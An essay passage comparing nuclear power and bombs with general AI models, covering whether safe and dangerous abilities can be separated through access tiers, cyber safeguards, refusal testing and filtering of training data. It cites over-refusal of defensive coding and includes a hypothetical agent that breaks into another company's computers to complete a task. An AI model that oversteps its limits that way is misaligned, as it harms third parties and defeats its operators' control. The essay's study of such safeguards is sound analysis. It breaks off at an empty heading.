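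They are right, however, that a country can generate nuclear electricity without owning either kind of plant. It can buy low-enriched fuel abroad and leave the spent fuel unreprocessed. When Miller wrote, thirty-one countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for light-water reactors. The Soviet Union supplied fuel for the reactors it exported and took the spent fuel back, which kept the most sensitive steps in one place. Russia continued this practice.

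The United States has tried for decades to deny enrichment and reprocessing technology even to its closest partners, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the main nuclear suppliers to stop selling it to any state that did not already have it, but they could not agree. President Obama fell back on negotiating conditions with individual countries. If civil and military technology had been as physically separate as Klyman and Piliero suggest, neither president would have needed to seek these restrictions.

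### The 1946 hope of spoiling the material for bombs

American officials recognised the overlap between atomic bombs and atomic power within months of Hiroshima. In March 1946 five consultants to the State Department, of whom only Oppenheimer was a physicist, finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. They judged that atomic energy for peace and atomic energy for bombs were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent" (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

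The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning that material into a weapon. Uranium mining therefore counted as dangerous, even though it is only an early step toward a bomb. So did any reactor that could make bomb material after fairly minor changes in operation. The report classed radioactive tracers for medicine and research as safe, along with small research reactors and, with less confidence, some large power stations.

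The consultants' case for the power stations relied on "denaturing". Manufacturers denature industrial alcohol by adding something that makes it unfit to drink but leaves it fit to burn. The consultants thought that plutonium and uranium-235 could be denatured by mixing in another isotope, a form of the same element with a different mass. The mixture would be a poor explosive but a good fuel, and ordinary chemistry could not separate the isotopes. They estimated that a government that seized the fuel from one such power station might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs.

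Barnard and colleagues saw a serious limit to this scheme. The fuel for safe reactors had to come from dangerous ones, which could also supply material for bombs. Because the dangerous reactors would generate power as they made this fuel, the group expected roughly half of all atomic electricity to come from them. It also warned that the line between safe and dangerous would move as the technology changed.

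Some of the public took denaturing for a complete solution. On 9 April, twelve days after publishing the report, the State Department (1946) issued a clarification by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Seaborg. They wrote that no system of control based only on denaturing could be safe, and that the report had never claimed otherwise. Removing the added isotope would take a plant like the wartime uranium works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but smaller. A country would probably need one to three years to build the plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. A country that already had the plant would need only some months.

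Some denatured material would remain usable in a weapon, though with much less effect. The scientists still expected denaturing to help. In the State Department statement, they explained that a material's value as an explosive depends "to some extent on different properties" from those that matter in peacetime use. That seems about right for materials in general, but the difference gave the world a delay of perhaps a year or two, and only if there was monitoring.

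The idea of denaturing nuclear fuel partly survived. Ordinary reactor fuel is, in effect, uranium-235 denatured with uranium-238, and anyone who wants to make a bomb from it must enrich it further. Nobody found an equally good way to denature the plutonium that power reactors make.

### India's explosion of 1974

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. Indian scientists extracted the plutonium in a reprocessing plant that India had built itself.

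The Indian government said it had kept its promise because the test was a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would not accept such an interpretation, and it cut off nuclear co-operation after the test. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the work, said publicly that the device had been a bomb. The label had some precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union had both tried using nuclear explosives, which are also weapons, for jobs such as excavation and freeing natural gas.

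India's case confirms the difference between reactors and bombs in one respect. Nobody turned the CIRUS reactor into a bomb, and about fourteen years passed between its start-up and the explosion. But a peaceful reactor supplied the material, and Indian scientists trained in North America helped supply the knowledge. The agreement had assumed that the parties meant the same thing by "peaceful", but they did not.

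CIRUS was not a power station, though. The explosion shows that civilian nuclear help can lead to a bomb, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a country simply buys reactors to generate electricity.

### Fuhrmann and Miller on whether civilian programmes spread weapons

Political scientists have tried to answer both questions with data from many countries. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 in which one country promised another civilian nuclear help. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. The pattern held even for help that looked harmless, such as training nuclear scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

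Civilian help could matter because a government with trained engineers and a working reactor can build a bomb more cheaply and quickly than one starting from nothing, so a threat that would once have seemed too small to justify the expense may now be enough. But a government that already wants a bomb also has good reason to ask for civilian help, which could partly explain Fuhrmann's correlation.

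Miller asked a narrower question, counting a country as having a nuclear energy programme only if it had a power reactor in operation or under construction. Research reactors and agreements alone did not count. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed agreements on nuclear power but had not begun building a power reactor by 2003. The CIRUS research reactor alone would not have given India an energy programme by this definition, although India was also building power reactors by the time it tested a nuclear device.

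Miller then compared countries year by year from 1954 to 2000. In a given year, a country with an operating power reactor had a 0.17% chance of starting a weapons programme, while a country without one had a 0.25% chance. When he included reactors under construction, the comparison reversed, with a 0.51% chance for countries with an energy programme and 0.20% for the rest. But countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to attempt. When Miller allowed for this and for political conditions such as rivalries and alliances, the effect shrank. He ran nine versions of the analysis and could not distinguish the effect of an energy programme from zero in any of them.

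That does not prove there was no effect. Miller's percentages imply only about fifteen new weapons programmes in the whole period, four of them in countries that had built a power reactor or were building one. He acknowledges that recoding a single country can change the results. In one version, which allowed for wealth and industry, an energy programme raised the odds of seeking a bomb by 40%, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out either no effect or a considerably larger one. Industrial capacity mattered far more, multiplying the odds by about seven.

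The record of who built a bomb is just as thin. Since 1954, four of the nine countries that sought a bomb alongside an energy programme have succeeded, compared with three of the eight that sought one without an energy programme. Miller put North Korea in the second group because its reactors did not appear to be for electricity. If he had put it in the first, the success rates would have been 50% and about 29%.

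The histories of individual countries suggest that power stations rarely prompted governments to seek a bomb. Twenty-eight countries had built or started building power reactors before 2010 and never seriously tried to make a bomb. Argentina is the only country where a power reactor was already running when a weapons programme began, and historians dispute whether it ever wanted the weapon. France, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all started their weapons programmes before they began building power reactors.

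### Why so few power programmes led to bombs

Miller accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also makes building one politically harder.

Part of the reason is that an energy programme attracts attention. Its operators buy equipment abroad, build large, visible plants, and usually admit inspectors. Miller examined sixty declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking a bomb. The assessments underestimated the weapons programme in 14.8% of cases where the country also had an energy programme, compared with 51.5% where it did not. American analysts were not much more accurate overall about countries with energy programmes, because they often overestimated those countries' progress towards a bomb. But for preventing the spread of weapons, a false alarm is usually less harmful than a missed programme, at least if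 it doesn't lead to bombing.

An introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* notes that many of the nuclear programmes that other states targeted for attack were officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards. The best-known example is Iraq's Osirak reactor, which Israel bombed in 1981. The *Foreign Affairs* essay on AI says Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi programme, but Miller's account makes that hard to accept. After the strike, Iraq secretly acquired enrichment technology, and by the Gulf War of 1990–91 it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon. American intelligence had missed this partly because it expected Iraq to pursue a bomb through a power reactor.

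A country that depends on nuclear electricity also has more to lose. When Taiwanese officials discussed in 1977 how to respond to American pressure over their weapons work, most thought Taiwan had to give way, because it expected to get half its electricity from nuclear power and the United States controlled the fuel. Threats to nuclear supplies also helped persuade South Korea to give way. Both countries relied on American protection, so fuel was only part of the pressure on them.

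The technical overlap mattered more where the pressure was weak. France chose gas-cooled graphite reactors that could make both electricity and weapons plutonium, and the United States imposed no sanctions. South Africa cited its energy programme to justify an enrichment plant, then used the plant to make material for bombs. India and Pakistan also used civilian plans to justify the facilities that supplied their weapons, and the United States waived its sanctions on both when other priorities seemed more urgent.

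Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less than their titles suggest. Training, equipment and research reactors can bring a country closer to a bomb, as Fuhrmann found, while a large power programme may attract enough scrutiny and create enough dependence on suppliers to offset that advantage. Whether it does depends on how suppliers and inspectors act. Miller thinks the fear that power stations would spread bombs may have helped prevent that outcome, because it led governments to build controls that weakened the link. He also worries about what will happen as the United States loses its share of the reactor market and, with it, some of its leverage.

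Even when the controls worked, they often left countries within reach of a bomb. Of the twenty-one countries that developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, fifteen had energy programmes. These countries may be able to build a bomb at fairly short notice, which is safer than having one but leaves atomic power and atomic bombs only partly separated.

Atomic bombs and atomic power stations were highly separable as finished devices, much less so in their materials and plants, and least so in the knowledge and staff they required. Opposing bombs while favouring power stations was still a realistic position for anyone who also accepted controls on fuel and reprocessing.

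In the late 1940s, Swedish planners wanted an energy programme that would produce plutonium for possible weapons as a by-product. By the early 1960s, their reactors relied on American heavy water, and using them for bombs would have broken the spirit of the agreement under which Sweden had obtained it. The cheaper alternative, a light-water reactor, needed enriched American fuel and came with American inspections. For these and other reasons, Sweden gave up the idea of a bomb but kept its nuclear power stations.

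## Whether a general AI model can be split into safe and dangerous parts

Sweden could give up the bomb and keep its nuclear power stations because they were different devices, and because suppliers and inspectors could watch the fuel that connected them. Someone who wants AI to cure diseases but fears what it could do to computer networks has a similar choice only if developers can build a model with the useful abilities and without the dangerous ones.

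### The claim that AI has no peaceful mode

Klyman and Piliero think developers cannot split a general AI model into safe and dangerous parts. They write that no "mode" separates peaceful AI systems from harmful ones. A system that helps scientists synthesise new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and a platform that writes a company's mass emails could just as easily write disinformation. They distinguish peaceful from military nuclear technology more sharply than history supports, but their claim about AI doesn't depend on that distinction.

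In their essay for AI Frontiers, Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz first contrast how widely nuclear technology and AI can be used. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important political use of fission is still the bomb. AI has uses in almost every industry, and they call it "not a weapon at all". They add that AI needs no ingredient that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium. Advanced chips come closest, since a handful of companies dominate their design and manufacture, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of them into China, and better algorithms get more out of each chip.

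Even perfect control of chips would not separate safe AI from dangerous AI. Uranium enriched to 4% is a different material from uranium enriched to 90%, whereas the same chips can train a maths tutor or a hacking tool. A government could limit the computing power used for any one model, but that would hold back the useful abilities along with the dangerous ones.

A general-purpose technology can still have safe uses that are separable from its dangerous ones. Chemistry is used throughout the economy, yet a dye factory need not make nerve gas. Kahn and Horowitz mostly use AI's breadth to argue that the nuclear comparison exaggerates the danger, and they consider it uncertain whether AI will help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction. Klyman and Piliero conclude nearly the opposite, that a danger is harder to contain when it is mixed into everything. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*,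 Makrehchi (2025) compares AI's risks to those of nuclear technology and its reach to that of the Industrial Revolution, and sees no conflict between the two comparisons. If he is right, AI's many peaceful uses don't show that it is safe.

Together, the two essays support a stronger claim than either makes alone, which is that a developer cannot build the useful model without also building the dangerous one. The abilities to understand text, reason, write code and carry out long tasks make a model both useful across the economy and dangerous. The developer can only decide who may use it and for what.

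### One software flaw and its two uses

The claim is easiest to check in software security. Suppose someone asks a model to examine a program that opens image files. The model works out what the code does, then looks for places where it could do something its programmer never intended, such as accepting more data than the program has set aside memory for. To confirm that a flaw is real, the model makes a test file that crashes the program.

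So far a defender and an attacker would have asked for the same work. The defender now has the model rewrite the faulty lines and rerun the test to see whether the program still crashes. The attacker has it turn the crash into an exploit that makes the program run the attacker's commands. Defenders sometimes need to do part of this exploit work too, because a company with hundreds of reported flaws has to know which ones an attacker could use. A repair protects people only once they have installed it, so attackers may still be able to use the flaw for weeks after the defender has finished.

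Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 models, describes crashes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found in version 147 of the Firefox browser. The flaws were gone in version 148. Anthropic later gave newer models the same crashes and asked them for working exploits against the old version, in a test setup without several of the browser's normal protections. Mythos 5.1 produced one in 245 of 250 attempts, and Opus 5, released a little earlier, did so in 131. The crashes that had helped Firefox's developers make repairs were also good starting points for an attack.

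Another of Anthropic's tests offers some hope of separating the two skills. The company tested its models on 228 open-source projects and scored them on whether they could find a flaw and how far they could exploit it. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 both found flaws in about 79% of trials, but Mythos 5.1 gained full control of the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5.

The two models also score about the same on Anthropic's index of general capability, at roughly 162 and 161, with error margins far wider than the gap. Skill at building exploits therefore doesn't rise exactly in step with a model's other abilities. This is fairly good evidence against the strongest form of the claim, though a model that builds 131 working exploits in 250 attempts still has the skill. Anthropic also compared finished models and didn't try to train one skill without the other.

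### Two versions of one model

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The two have identical weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model can do. Anyone can use Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards (training, filters and access rules that limit what a model will do and for whom), and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. At launch, these were certain American organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the same way in June, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described those two as one underlying model as well.

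Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A detector monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything that seems related to cybersecurity. A separate model then examines the flagged conversations and helps decide which to block. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Anthropic says that, as a result, Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, although it has the weights of the strongest cyber model the company had released.

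Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 search for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but uses safeguards to block the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. Defenders generally have the source code of their own products and attackers often don't, so Anthropic treats a request about a compiled program as a sign of bad intent, though it accepts that some people have innocent reasons for asking. The restriction therefore separates two kinds of user, imperfectly, even though the permitted and blocked searches involve much the same skill.

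Anthropic chose a wide safety margin, so some harmless work gets blocked too. Fable 5.1 refuses more defensive coding than Opus 5 does, though much less than Fable 5 did. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which uses the stronger Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs for a person to review. This gives ordinary business customers some of Mythos 5.1's defensive abilities without giving them the model.

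In biology, too, the same weights produce both useful and dangerous abilities. Mythos 5.1 scored highest on most of Anthropic's life-science tests, including protein design and organic chemistry. Anthropic also judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It thought, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

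OpenAI took a similar approach that September with its Astra model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed it as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced features. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but the company declined to name them.

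OpenAI trained the public version to refuse harmful cyber requests. In the company's own tests, which used prompts designed to get past those refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters are meant to catch the prompts that get through. OpenAI also has Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky, so whether a request counts as dangerous can depend on who sends it.

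### Access rules and physical limits

Reactor fuel enriched to 4% cannot explode like a bomb, regardless of who owns it or what they intend. Making it usable in a bomb takes an enrichment plant and a good deal of time. By contrast, an access rule for an AI model leaves the dangerous ability in the model and lets the company decide who can use it. Anthropic can turn Fable 5.1 into Mythos 5.1 without retraining. The rule works only while the company chooses to keep it and can prevent thieves from copying the weights.

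It also depends on judging people's intentions correctly. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, on a filter that tells worrying nuclear questions from innocent ones. They tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts whose correct labels they had agreed on. But an engineering student and a would-be bomb maker may both ask how enrichment works. A nuclear inspector can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, which is much easier than determining what a stranger intends.

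Even in the atomic case, physics alone did not separate peaceful uses from dangerous ones. An enrichment plant stays peaceful mostly because of inspections and agreements, and in this respect a frontier model resembles an enrichment plant more than a power station. But diverting a plant to weapons work takes time and leaves traces, and building a second plant is a huge project. A model can answer a dangerous question in seconds, and a stolen copy works as well as the original.

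The rules may therefore not work for long. In its plan for cyber defence, OpenAI writes that frontier cyber capability is unlikely to remain concentrated. Once another developer offers similar abilities without similar restrictions, an attacker no longer needs Astra or Mythos. Access rules may gain time, as the scientists of 1946 expected denatured fuel to do, but how much depends on what competitors do, so nobody can work it out from the properties of a material.

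### Removing hazardous text before training

Access rules do not help with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that these models trailed the best closed models by only six to twelve months. The researchers, several of them from the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to make open-weight models safer by keeping the dangerous material out of their training data.

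A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. If a fact hardly ever appears there, the model may never learn it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained some on the whole collection and others on a filtered version.

The filter worked in two steps. A program searched each document for terms from a list taken from papers on hazardous biology, and let through any document with fewer than two of them. More than 90% passed. A small language model then screened the rest and removed those it classified as dangerous. The researchers also tried a stricter filter that removed everything the first step had caught. Even the two-step version added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

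The researchers tested what the models had learned with questions about biology that borders on weapons work but is fairly harmless in itself. In the harder version of the test, where the models could not compare the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Their other abilities showed no measurable loss.

To see whether the knowledge would come back, the researchers then trained the filtered models further, for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The models still resisted relearning it, whereas safeguards added after ordinary training usually fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many for anyone able to do this kind of training, and think obtaining good specialist text would be harder. The collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

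Filtering keeps hazardous knowledge out of a model but leaves its ability to use hazardous information it is given. The filtered models did well on hazardous questions when given the relevant passage. The researchers point out that this limit could be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. It could train a model without the hazardous knowledge, store that knowledge in a separate database, and open the database only to trusted users. This would be closer to the nuclear arrangement than Anthropic's or OpenAI's releases are, since the dangerous ingredient would be kept apart from the model.

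Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tested the same idea at Anthropic on material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of recognising harmful documents and chose a small language model trained on labelled examples. Filtering lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Scores on tests of harmless abilities did not fall significantly.

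The unfiltered model did barely better than random guessing, so the result is hard to extend to a model with extensive knowledge. Chen and colleagues also found that when they filtered too aggressively, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology. They leave open how precisely anyone can remove hazardous science when much of it is also useful.

The strongest results so far come from Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, so a model could still learn from the rest of a useful article that contained a dangerous sentence. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They reasoned that the two are about as hard to separate as hazardous and harmless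 science.

The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead reduced performance only to that of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The largest filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but its biology scores did not noticeably fall. The filter also became more effective as the models grew, which matters because frontier models are far larger than any of these.

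Rathi and Radford have shown that a model can know biology and be almost useless at medicine, which is more separation than Klyman and Piliero's claim would suggest. But the experiment removed the whole subject of medicine, and medical progress is one of the main benefits AI leaders promise. A developer who wants a model that can help create drugs but not neurotoxins needs a more selective method.

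### Why hacking and planning may be harder to remove

When other researchers filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, their models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour, perhaps because they had never learned to recognise it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for knowledge than for tendencies. Detailed scientific facts are precise and appear in a small share of documents, so a filter can catch most of them. A model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, almost anywhere, because neither depends on precise facts.

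Skill at finding software flaws fits neither category very well, and none of these experiments tried to remove it. Chen and colleagues counted coding among the harmless abilities their filter was supposed to preserve. Filtering out descriptions of past attacks would probably make a model worse at attacking software. But much of the skill is understanding what a program does, and every ordinary program in the training data helps teach that. A good programmer who had never read about hacking might still notice that a program accepts more data than it has room for. Removing all code from the data would deal with the problem, but the model would no longer be useful as a coding assistant.

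The ability to plan looks even harder to remove. Repair manuals, recipes, mathematical proofs and military histories all show people dividing a task into steps and changing course when something fails. After the main training, developers also teach planning directly by having models attempt long tasks and rewarding success. Filtering documents could not remove planning learned this way, and a developer selling AI agents wouldn't want to remove it.

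Biology has another advantage, because a person who learns how to make a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, whereas an attacker with a working exploit may need only an internet connection. These requirements exist outside the model and give biology some of the separation that nuclear technology gets from uranium.

Even in biology, a model that reasons well might reconstruct a fact filtered out of its training data from the general science that remains, and one that can search the web might find it there. Rathi and Radford found that filtering works better as models get larger, which suggests the opposite trend, but they tested only a range of small models. It is unclear which effect would be stronger in a frontier model.

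### Specialised models and Scientist AI

Another way to separate the benefits from the dangers is to build specialized models instead of a general one. AlphaFold, developed at Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its chemical building blocks. Biologists need these shapes to understand diseases and design drugs, and determining one by experiment could take years. DeepMind has released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and in 2024 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. AlphaFold cannot write an exploit or plan an attack, because its designers built it only to predict molecular structures.

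Evo 2, a model of DNA that the non-profit Arc Institute released with partners in 2025, combines specialisation with filtering. It learned from the genomes of a vast range of organisms, but its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life because they feared someone would use the model to design a dangerous virus. In their tests, the model did poorly on the excluded viruses. This sort of filtering is easier for a model trained only on genomes, because virus genomes are labelled with the virus's identity and usually its host.

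A narrow model can still be dangerous within its own field. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that when they changed their drug-design model to favour toxicity, it proposed about 40,000 molecules in less than six hours. These included known nerve agents, though nobody made any of the molecules. Klyman and Piliero's example of drugs and neurotoxins therefore holds even for a system that only designs molecules. Specialisation reduces the kinds of harm a developer has to guard against, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining uses are safe.

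Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has proposed a different division, between knowing and acting. In February 2025 he and his colleagues described a "Scientist AI" that would have broad knowledge but no goals of its own and no ability to carry out tasks in the world. One part would form theories to explain what people observe, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities instead of confident assertions. People could use the system to speed up research or to judge whether an AI agent's next action was likely to cause harm.

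Bengio's proposal mainly addresses harm that an AI system does without being asked, as in the Hugging Face break-in, and offers much less protection against people who misuse the system. A system that answers questions about pathogens or software honestly and accurately would be just as accurate for someone planning harm, so it would need access rules like those on Fable 5.1. Someone could also build an agent around it, using its predictions of the results of actions to help choose between them. The proposal is still a research programme, and it is not yet clear that such a system could be as useful as an agent.

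### Whether narrower systems could deliver the plenty

In 1946 a physicist could support atomic power stations and oppose atomic bombs, as long as someone controlled the fuel. It is harder to take that position on AI if the promised abundance requires a general model. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagined AI as a virtual biologist that would design and direct experiments as well as analyse data. A system that could do this would understand pathogens and be able to plan long projects. Anyone who wants it built is also asking for these dangerous abilities, and can oppose the danger only by demanding better safeguards or tighter limits on access.

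The obvious reply is that narrower systems could deliver much of the promise, so people could have the benefits and refuse the general model. AlphaFold makes this reply hard to dismiss, because it has done more for biology than most promises about AI have so far, without the abilities that AI leaders warn about. Specialised systems also do well at weather forecasting, and single-purpose models may solve many other problems.

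But AlphaFold had unusual advantages. It learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that scientists had determined by experiment over about half a century, and it had a clear measure of success, since a predicted shape can be checked against the real one. Few problems in medicine have so much clean data. Predicting a protein's shape is also only one step in developing a drug. Someone still has to choose a target, design a molecule and run trials in people. Much of that work is judgement and organisation, which is why Amodei wanted a virtual biologist rather than a better instrument.

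Narrow systems would contribute even less to Altman's version of abundance. "Intelligence too cheap to meter" means being able to do almost any intellectual task cheaply, which a collection of specialised models would not make possible. A company could train separate models for law, accounting and programming, but each would still have to understand language and solve unfamiliar problems, and the programming model would have the same skill that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict.

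There is some room between AlphaFold and Mythos for general models with particular abilities missing or weakened. Filtering could remove hazardous biology from a model that still writes and reasons well. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 suggests that developers might also be able to somewhat limit a model's ability to build exploits without weakening it much elsewhere. Few customers would notice the difference in most office work, but security teams and biologists working on vaccines would, because their work is closest to the dangerous uses.

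Someone could therefore consistently favour specialised AI and oppose general AI, but they would have to accept a smaller promise. Specialised AI might bring better drugs, materials and forecasts, but it would not supply cheap intellectual work of every kind. Franck and his colleagues were ready to make a similar trade in 1945, when they considered doing without atomic power stations. Google DeepMind, which has the best record with specialised systems, also builds general ones.

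## Danger from human use and danger from the system itself

Access rules and filtered training data mostly protect against people who would use a model to do harm, and do less to prevent harm that nobody intended. One objection to the atomic comparison is that a bomb is dangerous only because of how people decide to use it, while an AI system could be dangerous whatever its owners decide. Much of this is true, but the physicists who built the bomb also worried that it might cause harm nobody intended, and two of them died in accidents with its parts.

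### Four sources of harm

Misuse, accident, misalignment and rivalry can each make a powerful technology harmful. Misuse means that people use a system for a harmful end, as when a government bombs a city or a criminal has a model write an exploit. An accident is harm caused by a mistake or a fault. Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and it leads to loss of control if people can no longer correct or stop the system. Rivalry makes the other three more likely, because competitors who fear falling behind skip tests and give themselves less time to decide.

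Real cases often involve more than one kind of danger. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. The false signal was an accident, but it could have killed people only if someone had acted on it. Rivalry also contributed to the danger, because each side feared that the other would strike first.

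The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in the mid-1980s, is harder to classify. Its designers wanted to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, once someone activated it, it checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and for a loss of contact with the high command. If it detected both, a small crew in a bunker could send launch orders to the surviving missiles.

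A Perimeter launch after a real attack would have been deliberate, with most of the decision made in advance, while a launch after an earthquake and a communications failure would have been an accident. Neither would have been misalignment. Although Perimeter's designers meant it to be very hard for an enemy to stop, it worked through conditions they had fixed and could not devise a new plan if someone blocked the old one.

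Suppose a company tells an AI agent to solve a security exercise, and the agent breaks into another company's computers to do so. This is misalignment, because the agent pursued its task by means its operators would have forbidden. It isn't misuse, because nobody intended the break-in, and no component failed as the satellite's sensors did. Nor is it loss of control if the operators can still switch the agent off. If a badly written instruction caused the break-in, someone could fairly call it an accident as well.

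### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The atomic scientists had to consider one catastrophe that required no enemy. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) includes a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos. Bethe recalled that at a meeting of about eight physicists in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If the bomb's heat started this reaction, and it heated the surrounding air enough to continue, the whole atmosphere might burn.

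Oppenheimer thought this was a terrible possibility and went to tell Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory. Bethe calculated the chances and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes Bethe as saying in 1982 that he had never believed in the danger and would not have bothered to go to Compton.

Teller later had the physicist Emil Konopinski study the problem at Los Alamos. In August 1946, a year after the first atomic test, he and Konopinski wrote up a full calculation with Cloyd Marvin. It is unclear how closely that calculation follows the reasoning they had relied on before the test.

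A nuclear fire can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. When nitrogen nuclei fuse, the fragments pass their energy to nearby nuclei and then to electrons. The hot electrons give off radiation as they fly past nuclei, and air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes instead of heating the next region. The physicists therefore calculated a safety factor, the energy lost divided by the energy gained. The fire dies out as long as this factor stays above 1.

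No one had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed the nuclei reacted almost every time they touched and all the energy stayed where the reaction occurred. Even so, energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature, though the safety factor fell to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees.

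The danger was smaller than that thin margin suggests, because no bomb could have heated enough air to such a temperature. The physicists considered a ball of air 57 metres in radius, since fragments would escape from a much smaller one before giving up their energy. Heating it that much would require splitting more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, while the bombs of 1945 each split about a kilogram. In a larger fire, the radiation would also collide with hot electrons and carry off still more of their energy.

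The three physicists said there was still a distant chance that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself, and they called further work highly desirable.

Before the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. The flash lasted so long that James Conant, the president of Harvard, thought for a moment that it had. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton had approved the test after putting the odds of disaster at slightly less than one in three million. Hans Bethe said she had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that there had been no chance at all. According to John Horgan, Bethe said the thought of a burning atmosphere never crossed his mind at the test. He worried that a part he had helped design would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

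So the atomic scientists did consider a danger in the system itself, one that well-meaning people could have set off in a careful test. They could largely settle the question by calculation, because they understood the forces between nuclei, they could use worst-case figures for what they didn't know, and studying air does not change how it behaves. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the danger of the much larger hydrogen bomb "does not lie in physical nature but in human behavior".

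People who cite the atomic precedent as a reason to believe AI's builders usually count only the physicists' warnings that came true. But the same physicists also examined an apocalyptic warning from one of their own group and rejected it after doing the calculations. Part of the reason to trust them is that they could tell a real danger from an imaginary one. AI developers can't do the same for misalignment, because nobody can calculate a safety factor for a frontier model and show that it stays above 1 under the worst assumptions.

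### How Daghlian and Slotin died

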